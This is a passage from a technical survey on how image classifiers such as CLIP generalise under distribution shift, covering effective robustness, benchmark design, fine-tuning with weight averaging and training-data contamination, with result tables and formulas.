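Earlier studies, including a large one by Florian Wenzel and colleagues in 2022, had reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues argue that these studies missed it because of the models they included. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten starting networks together, the points formed a vertical band, as in the earlier study, and the downward trends were no longer visible. Selecting models by standard accuracy also hides the trade-off. They criticise one benchmark whose creators tuned every method for standard accuracy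 and then reported no correlation between standard and shifted accuracy. Standard accuracy was 98–99% for every method, a range so narrow that the data could hardly have shown a correlation.

These results show that reversals happen but not how often, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The trade-off also does not limit what is achievable on Camelyon17, because the best methods there build in extra knowledge of the task and beat every classifier in the experiment on both tests.

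Teney and colleagues also suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under mild shifts, shifted accuracy rises with standard accuracy. Under larger shifts, this relationship breaks down or reverses, and under extreme ones every model has low shifted accuracy. They call this ordering informal, and it doesn't hold if size is measured by lost accuracy. ImageNet classifiers lost more than 40 points on ObjectNet, yet standard accuracy still predicts accuracy on it well. The pattern may depend more on how reliable the training cues remain than on how many points are lost.

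### Wrong labels that a network memorises

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately created conditions in which models with higher standard accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. In their first experiment, networks had to decide whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were below five. The researchers mislabelled some of the images and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained each network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Standard and shifted accuracy were positively correlated when few labels were wrong and negatively correlated when many were.

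They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, in which the region of the world partly predicted the type of object. The results depended on the labels and on how closely the networks fitted them.

| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | Rising |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Complete | Falling |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Incomplete | Rising, but weaker |

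The networks in the last row were smaller, stopped training early or had stronger regularisation. So in these experiments the spurious cue reversed the trend only when the networks also memorised wrong labels.

The researchers argue that real signs of a class can't help a network memorise a wrong label. If an image shows an airport but is labelled "stadium", the features that identify airports are evidence against that label. The network has to use something irrelevant that distinguishes this image from other airports, such as the colour of a nearby field. Relying on these irrelevant features does little harm to accuracy on the standard test, but a shift that alters them can change the predicted class of many images.

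In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, more training data raised standard accuracy whether or not some labels were wrong. When some were wrong, more data also lowered shifted accuracy, because the larger dataset contained more wrong labels and the classifier used more irrelevant features to memorise them. Standard and shifted accuracy were negatively related when the shift pushed against the classifier's weights, but the relationship became positive again as the shift's direction became perpendicular to them.

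Label noise with a probability of 0.5 far exceeds the estimated 6% or so of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set. The satellite experiment therefore shows a possible cause of reversals rather than a likely one for ImageNet models. It is more relevant when developers fit a model very closely to a large dataset collected automatically from the web.

### Whether a clean line is a fault in the benchmark

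A clean line makes effective robustness easy to interpret, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with one is misspecified for testing whether models rely on spurious cues. Researchers often use shifted test sets for this purpose. If a model relies on such cues and the shift makes them harmful, gains in standard accuracy should stop carrying over to the shifted set. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance and shows that the line disappears when they hold, so a benchmark with a clean line doesn't meet them.

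The last column of the cow and camel table shows a benchmark of this kind. Standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly there, and the classifier that makes no use of the animal scores highest on both tests. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that this classifier generalises best.

The danger is greater in medicine. Stanford HAI describes a collection of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, inserted as treatment after diagnosis. A model learned to detect the tube. If the shifted test came from another hospital where most such patients also had tubes, the model could do well on both the standard and shifted tests and still miss undiagnosed patients.

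Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks, including datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, and found that standard accuracy still closely predicted shifted accuracy on most of them. They recommend building better benchmarks by looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that make a cue stop predicting the label.

*Accuracy on the Line*, by contrast, reports clean linear trends between standard and shifted accuracy on shifts that users really face, including satellite photographs from later years and animals at new camera locations. It argues that someone who sees such a trend on one shift can reasonably expect it on similar shifts, and can then choose a model by its standard accuracy. The paper limits this advice to cases where the trend holds, and explicitly rejects working on standard accuracy alone.

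The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. One is about whether standard accuracy predicts accuracy on a given set of images, and the other is about whether that set can reveal a particular weakness. ImageNet-V2 can show how well a classifier handles newly gathered photographs of the same kind, but not that it ignores backgrounds, because the backgrounds in those photographs probably help about as much as they did in ImageNet. The practical disagreement, which neither paper settles, is about how often cues such as backgrounds become harmful when a classifier is in use.

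Stanford HAI reports a broader recommendation to prefer benchmarks without a clean line. The theory doesn't fully support this as a rule for choosing benchmarks. A shift that exposes spurious cues breaks the line, but a repetitive test set or a change in covariance can also break it without involving a spurious cue. For example, noisy CIFAR-10 images have an R² of 0.44, but that doesn't make them a good test of reliance on backgrounds. Researchers still need to know which cue changed and whether the change made it misleading.

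Shifted accuracy can also rise in a nearly straight line with standard accuracy across a whole test set, yet fall on some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an automatic search to find subsets of well-known shifted test sets on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the images. Overall accuracy can still rise in such cases. Suppose that for each extra point of standard accuracy, models lose half a point on 60% of the shifted images and gain two points on the other 40%. Their overall shifted accuracy then rises by half a point.

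The images in each subset also had related content, which makes them more useful than a random collection of failures. But a search over thousands of images can find some falling trends by chance, so anyone who uses such a subset should check that the trend holds for models not used in the search.

### What to check before quoting a figure

The first check is a scatter plot with each baseline model as a separate point. *Accuracy on the Line* recommends publishing one along with the standard and shifted accuracies. The plot can reveal a bend, or two groups of models that follow different lines, which a single R² would not show. On the wildlife-camera task, for example, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from those trained from scratch. When the groups were fitted separately, R² was 0.88 for the pretrained networks and 0.54 for the others. A score on this task therefore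 depends on which group supplies the baseline, and it is much less certain if the baseline comes from networks trained from scratch.

Converting R² into a typical error makes it easier to judge. The spread of models around the line is √(1 − R²) times the spread of their shifted accuracies, measured on the scale used for the fit. If shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error is roughly 7.5 points for an R² of 0.44, 2.6 points for 0.93, and 0.6 points for 0.996. An effective robustness of +3 points would be ordinary in the first case and remarkable in the last. Because a wide range of accuracies can raise R² without reducing the typical error, it is also useful to check how far individual baseline models lie from the line.

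Researchers can't establish a slope from baseline models that all have nearly the same standard accuracy. If they kept only the final or most accurate version of each model, they may also have discarded the versions that would have revealed a falling trend.

The tested model's standard accuracy may lie above the range used to fit the line, as the EfficientNet-L2's did. To get some idea of the risk of extrapolating, one can refit the line without the most accurate baseline models and check how well it predicts them. On ImageNet-A, a line fitted only to models less accurate than ResNet-50 would predict the omitted models badly.

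## Comparing models trained on different data

The baseline trend describes models trained on ImageNet. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models trained instead on captioned images from the web. These models were far above the trend.

CLIP combines two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images to bring each image's numbers closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. This makes CLIP a zero-shot classifier, which needs none of ImageNet's labelled training images.

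*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports CLIP's results on seven natural shifts. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models, and the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, it scored 88.9%, while the ResNet-50 scored 36.1%.

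Class names can also affect this comparison. YTBB-Robust has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers count an ImageNet model as right if it answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". With CLIP, they can write a caption about a person instead. Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain coming from a few sets. A paper that makes this comparison should therefore state which names it used.

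### A home test for only some of the models

The ImageNet validation set is a home test only for models trained on ImageNet. For CLIP it is another shifted test set.

Suppose one model was trained on ImageNet and another on web data. Each does better on its home test, which uses held-out images from its own source, and both classify 62.6% of a set of drawings correctly. Suppose also that, within each group of models trained on the same source, the baseline trend between accuracy on the home test and accuracy on the drawings is a straight line with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, and that both models lie exactly on their groups' lines.

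| | ImageNet model | Web model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet test | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy on web test | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy on drawings | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Effective robustness, ImageNet as reference | 0 | +13.2 |
| Effective robustness, web test as reference | +13.2 | 0 |

The web model looks robust in the fourth row because its ImageNet score is low for a model of its ability, so the line predicts a lower accuracy for it on the drawings. The ImageNet model looks robust in the fifth row for the same reason.

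Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call ImageNet the "reference distribution" because "in-distribution" would be imprecise for models that never trained on it. However, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still lists ImageNet as in-distribution when it tests CLIP.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) agree in *Quality Not Quantity* that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on web data. But they argue that a model can still be called robust, in the sense Taori and colleagues use, if it has no accuracy gap between two test sets on which people have none. This definition doesn't make the baseline neutral, because the models used to fit it were all trained on data like that in one of the two test sets.

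### Which part of CLIP made the difference

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its effective robustness: the number of training images, where they came from, the use of language in training, the use of captions at test time, and the contrastive training objective (which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart).

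"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of language by comparing a model trained on captions with one trained on class labels for the same images. The captions came from the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, which were recovered for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on most natural shifts, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model from CLIP's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

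They then tried the reverse, keeping web images and removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on about 15 million YFCC images from Flickr without their captions. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to label 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the network on those as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and had similar effective robustness.

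The other possible causes had little effect on CLIP's robustness. In over a hundred experiments with different captions at test time, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images.

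They ruled out the number of images by citing experiments that made ImageNet and CIFAR-10 smaller, which is weak evidence about a dataset of 400 million. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) provides some evidence at that scale. It compares accuracy on ImageNet photographs with particular features, such as an unusual pose or texture, with accuracy on all the labelled photographs. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from the web collection LAION followed the same trends, while models trained on OpenAI's data followed different ones. But the photographs all came from the standard test images, so the result may not hold for drawings or new photographs.

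*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) is also consistent with the data explanation. CLIP outperformed the corresponding ImageNet models on natural shifts, but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. If CLIP were better at classifying unfamiliar images in general, it should have outperformed them on more of those tests.

The training objective may still matter on some shifts. Dünkel and colleagues generated images of snow, cartoons and other shifts, and used them to compare networks of the same design and size. Networks pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned were more robust than networks trained with supervision on the same data.

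To compare sources of training images, Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and Wikipedia. All six gave the same trend on ImageNet-V2. On other test sets, the best source depended on the shift. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps did best on ObjectNet.

Models trained on a mixture of two sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. Those trained on 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION fell between the trends for 15 million images from either source. Using all 30 million images raised accuracy but left the trend in nearly the same place, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's trend to the other's. Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to predict a mixture's trend without training a model on the mixture. Averaging the outputs of two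 models, each trained on one source, gave accuracies on the same trend as a single model trained on both.

These results suggest that CLIP's effective robustness depends more on how its training images relate to each test set than on the model itself.

### Two reference tests instead of one

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, by Shi, Carlini and colleagues, shows that the reversal in the invented example happens with real models. To build a test set from YFCC, they matched image tags to ImageNet class names, kept only images that matched exactly one class, and held out 50 images per class. This gave 22,550 images in 451 classes.

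YFCC-trained and ImageNet-trained models were compared on ImageNet-V2. With ImageNet as the reference test, the line for the YFCC models was mostly higher, so they appeared more robust. With the YFCC test as the reference, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher, even though the models and their answers on ImageNet-V2 were the same.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web-derived test, the predicted shifted accuracy β(x, y) satisfies

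logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

and the new score is

effective robustness = T − β(x, y)

where T is the actual shifted accuracy, as before. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from a least-squares fit to many models. Every model is now a point in three dimensions (its two reference accuracies and its shifted accuracy), and the fit is a plane through the cloud of points instead of a line. Models on the plane have zero effective robustness.

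In the invented example, each model has one accuracy of 80% and one of 70%, so weights of 0.5 each and a constant of −0.6 would predict 62.6% for both. Neither model would then have any effective robustness.

To fit the plane, the researchers needed models with many combinations of x and y. They trained networks on ImageNet, on web data, and on mixtures of the two in different proportions, and trained some on only part of a dataset. The table shows results for 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on both. The last two columns give the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

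| Shifted test set | R², one reference | R², two references | LAION models, one reference | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | | | +5.96 | 0.00 |

When the comparison includes web-trained models, ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor predictor of accuracy on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.216). Adding accuracy on the LAION test as a second predictor reduces the typical error from 9.2 points to 1.3.

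The LAION models' average of 5.96 points understates their original lead over the ImageNet models. The single-reference line here is fitted to all 107 models, not just the ImageNet ones, so it runs between the two groups. The ImageNet models averaged −5.05 points, which puts the LAION models 11 points ahead. With two references, the ImageNet models averaged −0.02 points and the difference between the groups disappeared.

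The average of zero also hides some variation, since a surplus on ObjectNet cancels deficits on the other three sets. The surplus and the deficits are small compared with the differences that the second reference removed.

### Whether the second test explains the gain or absorbs it

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. The plane predicts accuracy under distribution shift well, but that does not establish why the web-trained models do better.

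Suppose that training on web data teaches a model to recognise drawings. Web-trained models would then score higher on ImageNet-R, and also on the LAION test, because it comes from the same source as their training data. Because the two scores rise together, a regression will give weight to LAION accuracy, and the benefit of web training will raise the predicted ImageNet-R accuracy instead of the effective robustness. The LAION test may also contain drawings, since the researchers selected its images by matching captions to class names. It would then partly measure the skill that ImageNet-R is meant to test.

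Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference tests are closer to each other than either is to the shifted set. This assumption is more plausible when the shifted set is ImageNet-Sketch, if the LAION test consists almost entirely of photographs, which would need checking.

This objection is weaker when the shifted set contains ordinary photographs. The web-trained models' apparent advantage also vanished on ImageNet-V2, where drawings can't be the reason. Similarly, when models trained on ImageNet were compared with models trained on CIFAR-10, using two reference tests with proper labels reduced the ImageNet models' effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.91 to 0.56 points. So the home-test explanation is fairly convincing for newly gathered photographs, but much less certain for renditions and sketches, where CLIP's advantage was largest.

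Models that were not used in the fit provide another check. OpenCLIP is a public project that retrained CLIP on open data. Its models trained on 400 million LAION images had an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 39.80 points with one reference and 7.49 with two, so adding the second reference removed about four-fifths of the apparent advantage. On the other three shifted sets, their effective robustness with two references was within 1.4 points of zero.

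The remaining 7.49 points could be genuine robustness on renditions. They could also come from extrapolation, because the CLIP models used to fit the plane were trained on at most 15 million web images and used an older network design. Fitting the plane to some models trained on hundreds of millions of images would help distinguish these explanations, but training them is expensive.

The two-reference score also requires researchers to know what each model trained on and to hold out a test set from that data, so it can't be used for OpenAI's original CLIP. Comparing more than two datasets would require a reference test for each and many more models to fit the prediction. When all the models trained on the same data, the score is a poor replacement for the ordinary one. Among LAION models on ImageNet-V2, those that ranked higher on one score tended to rank lower on the other, with a rank correlation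 of −0.49.

The two-reference score gives reason to doubt that CLIP's training method would make a model more robust regardless of the images it was trained on. Fang and colleagues had already found evidence against that claim using a different method. The web-trained models are still just as good at classifying drawings.

### What fine-tuning does to the advantage

Training CLIP on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy a lot but removes most of its effective robustness. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on the best CLIP model. They either trained a new last layer and left the rest of the image network unchanged, or fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives accuracies in percent, with their proposed method in the last row.

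| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| New last layer | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

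Training a new last layer on ImageNet raises accuracy there by 8.6 points and lowers it on the shifted sets by only 0.8 points. Effective robustness therefore falls almost entirely because training on ImageNet raises ImageNet accuracy, and with it the accuracy predicted under shift. Fine-tuning every layer lowers actual accuracy under shift much more, by 4.8 points on average and by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A.

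The exception is ImageNet-V2, where accuracy rises with both methods. This is presumably because its makers copied ImageNet's data collection procedure, so training on ImageNet helps on both datasets.

Even a little ImageNet training can reduce robustness. When OpenAI's researchers fitted a last layer to 16 labelled images per class, the resulting model was about as accurate on ImageNet as the zero-shot model but less accurate under shift. The baseline trend can't account for this difference, since the two models have about the same standard accuracy.

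One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes which features the model uses. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested models on pictures of objects whose shape suggests one class and texture another. Zero-shot CLIP models classified these pictures by shape more often than other models did, and this preference weakened after fine-tuning on ImageNet. A model that relies more on texture should do worse on embroidery and sculptures, as the fine-tuned CLIP does.

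**Averaging the weights** is the method that Wortsman and colleagues call WiSE-FT. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the same model after fine-tuning. The combined model has the parameters

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. It is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run.

It is surprising that averaging the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works, because averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. Here the two models share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their parameters. The result is easier to understand if only the last layer was retrained, since averaging the parameters is then the same as averaging the models' outputs. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on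 shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average is closer to the output of whichever model is better on each kind of image.

With α = 0.5, the averaged model outperforms both of the models it averages on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. This conclusion doesn't depend on a baseline trend or a choice of reference test. Andreassen and colleagues had found no way to keep effective robustness at high accuracy, but WiSE-FT keeps some of it. The paper also reports slightly better results for an "optimal" α, but that α was chosen separately for each column using its test score, so the results for the fixed value are fairer to quote.

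The method also makes results less dependent on training settings. In ordinary fine-tuning, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. ImageNet accuracy would therefore be almost no help in choosing the rate that does better under shift. Two papers could also report different effects of fine-tuning on the same model only because they used different learning rates.

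Shi and colleagues also scored fine-tuned models with two references. Among models pretrained on LAION, WiSE-FT had a mean effective robustness of 4.68 points, compared with 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning. The WiSE-FT mean was lower than the 8.29 points measured with one reference, but still above the plane, and the gain was clearest on sketches (10.21 points). The researchers draw no firm conclusion because the method depends on knowing a model's training distribution, and it is unclear what that is for a model with averaged weights.

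### When the training data is undisclosed

OpenAI never released CLIP's training images, and those of several later models are also private. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) remarks that CLIP tends to do well on certain test sets, such as ImageNet-A. Without the training data, nobody can build a reference test that matches it and measure how much of that advantage would remain.

Recent comparisons often hold the network design fixed and let the data vary. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares CLIP with DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on images without captions, using versions with the same design and size. The paper describes this as a comparison of pretraining algorithms, but the two models also learned from different images, so a difference in robustness could come from the algorithm or the data. Neither model is consistently more robust, and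 their ranking on the paper's robustness measure reverses between JPEG compression and defocus blur.

Tu and colleagues' comparison of training methods has the same problem. At one standard model size, their CLIP model averaged 59% accuracy and a SigLIP model averaged 68%. SigLIP uses a different objective, but Google also trained it on a private web collection. Differences in data can have effects of similar size. The same study included two CLIP models of this size, each trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The one trained on LAION averaged 61% over ImageNet and six shifted sets, and the one trained on MetaCLIP, a more carefully balanced selection, averaged 67%.

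Two results for "CLIP trained on WIT" may come from models trained on unrelated data, because Tu and colleagues use "WIT" for OpenAI's private collection, while Nguyen and colleagues use it for the public Wikipedia dataset.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares large pretrained models with smaller methods trained on each benchmark's own images. The pretrained models did well on datasets in which the researchers controlled the shift, but often less well on real-world ones. The comparison is uneven because the smaller methods were always tested on benchmarks whose images they were trained on, while nobody can say which test sets, if any, differed from the large models' training data. *LAION-C* (2025) makes the related point that the usual shifted test sets, which were designed to differ from ImageNet, have become easier for models trained on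 web data.

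## When the shifted images are already in the training data

ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test set for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. But if a model was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, its training data almost certainly includes drawings of the same objects, and perhaps some of the test drawings themselves. For that model, ImageNet-Sketch may be closer to a standard test than to a test of robustness.

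### Copies, close matches and shared styles

Suppose two models each classify 60% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, but one trained only on photographs and the other on photographs and a million sketches. Someone who needs to sort sketches has no reason to prefer either. For someone who expects an unfamiliar kind of image, such as thermal images, the first model's score is better evidence, because it measures accuracy on a kind of image that was not in the training data. The second model's score shows only that it can recognise sketches after training on a million of them.

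Even as a guide to other sketches, the second model's score depends on what the million examples were.

| What the training data contain | Example | What the score still predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of test images, perhaps cropped or resized | The test set's own drawing of a beagle | Very little, since the model may have memorised the answers |
| Images that closely resemble test images | Another beagle drawn in the same pose | Accuracy on similar drawings, but not on unusual ones |
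| The same style or corruption | Sketches of other animals | Accuracy on new sketches, but not on other unfamiliar styles |

Copies are the easiest kind of overlap to count. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and treated two images as near copies if their lists were less than 0.05 apart. They found that LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, contains near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1.0% of those in ImageNet-R and none of those in ObjectNet. ImageNet's own training images include near copies of 2.7% of its validation images.

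These copies can't account for much of a model's score. If a model would otherwise get half the sketches right, memorising 3.1% of them perfectly would add only about 1.6 points. The real gain is probably smaller, because CLIP learns from captions and a web caption may not name the object. Among sketches with a nearly identical training image, a CLIP model trained on LAION got about 69% right.

### Removing the closest matches

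The same model correctly classified only 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION. This difference may not be due to similar training images, because typical drawings of common objects are easier to recognise and also more likely to have counterparts on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images from the training data and retrained CLIP.

They used ImageNet to decide how similar was too similar. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between test image t and training image x, measured as the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, so that identical images score 1. For each test image, they found its closest match among ImageNet's training images:

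m(t) = the largest s(t, x) over all ImageNet training images x

Pruning then removed every LAION image that was more similar to any test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet was.

The researchers started with the 200 million images that remained after they removed duplicates within LAION-400M, and added ImageNet's training images, with captions such as "a photo of a beagle". They pruned this collection separately for each of six test sets and trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each result.

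| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | Accuracy on it before | Accuracy on it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 377,000 | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,000 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 266,000 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 139,000 | 23.3% | 23.0% |

Only the drops on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are large enough to interpret. For the models in the last four rows, pruning removed less than 0.2% of the collection, yet their accuracy on ObjectNet ranged from 43.7% to 45.3%. Accuracy can therefore differ by a point or so between training runs on almost the same data.

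The drop on sketches is small compared with CLIP's advantage over the baseline trend. That trend predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with the pruned CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP exceeded this prediction by roughly 36 points before pruning and 31 points after. The experiment therefore rules out copies and very close matches as the main reason for CLIP's high accuracy on drawings.

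Pruning LAION doesn't rule out that a model is familiar with the sketch style. Pruning for a sketch of a dog removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and chairs, and a model might combine those with photographs of dogs. The pruning also equalised only how similar the closest match was in LAION and ImageNet, not how many fairly close matches each had. The pruned LAION collection still had 8.9 million images with at least 90% of the maximum similarity to ImageNet-Sketch that the pruning rule allowed, while ImageNet had 131,000.

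### Removing a whole style

Several of the same researchers tested the effect of style a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "sample contamination", in which training data contain copies or near copies of test images, from "domain contamination", in which they contain images in the same style as the test images.

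To separate the styles, one annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by their texture. Photographs keep fine texture, while drawings, paintings and graphics usually simplify it. The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the validation images the classifiers accepted were classified correctly. Among the 200 million LAION images, the classifiers found 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The researchers set aside the remaining 64% as too uncertain.

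They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on collections of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. Some of these sets come from DomainNet, another benchmark, which includes photographs, paintings, clip art and quick drawings.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
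| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was only a little over half as high, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The filter had also removed the ambiguous images, but their absence can't be the main cause of the drop, because the collection in the second row lacks them too and its model did almost as well as the one trained on random images. Another possible cause is that the filter removed objects that people draw more often than they photograph. The researchers didn't control for this, but the steady accuracy on photographs suggests that the effect was small.

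The table probably understates the loss, because the test sets also contain natural and ambiguous images. The annotator checked 1,000 images from each set and found 49 natural images in the ImageNet-Sketch sample, and 22 natural and 119 ambiguous images in the ImageNet-R sample. After the classifiers cleaned the test sets, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on random images.

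The two experiments are compatible because the first removed the training images closest to the test drawings but kept most of the drawings in the training data. When the researchers applied their classifiers to the collection that the 2023 study had pruned for all six test sets at once, they still found at least 11 million renditions.

The second experiment shows that web photographs alone did not give these models their high accuracy on drawings, but it doesn't show that exposure to drawings accounts for all of that accuracy. The model trained on photographs still reached 17.8%, far above chance on sets with hundreds of classes, so it had learned something that carried over. Adding photographs to the training data also reduced the number of renditions a model needed to reach the same accuracy.

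On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, models trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on random LAION images, so style does not explain CLIP's advantage on these photographic shifts either. The advantage must come from something else, such as the variety of web photographs or the choice of ImageNet as the reference test.

The largest collection in these comparisons had 57 million images, a small fraction of what current models train on. The relative loss on renditions was about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, and the researchers expect it to persist in larger collections. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it with billions of images.

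### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Training data can also already contain corrupted images. *LAION-C* reports that searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up web images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. The paper therefore introduces six distortions that should be very rare even in a collection of that size.

The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the test too. For each broad class they chose 273 validation photographs, leaving out any that showed objects from two classes. Each photograph appears with each of the six distortions at five levels, which gives 131,040 images. They tuned the levels so that the mildest was nearly always easy and, at the strongest, either people or a mid-sized model did no better than guessing (about 6% correct).

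The evaluation covered 58 vision models and two general-purpose systems from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels, with the best model chosen separately for each distortion from the 16 vision models in the main results.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
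| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and misaligns the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Adds 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Adds 100 to 1,200 scraps of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

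**Are the distortions really new to the models?** The paper's main numerical evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two collections of images. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these lists:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

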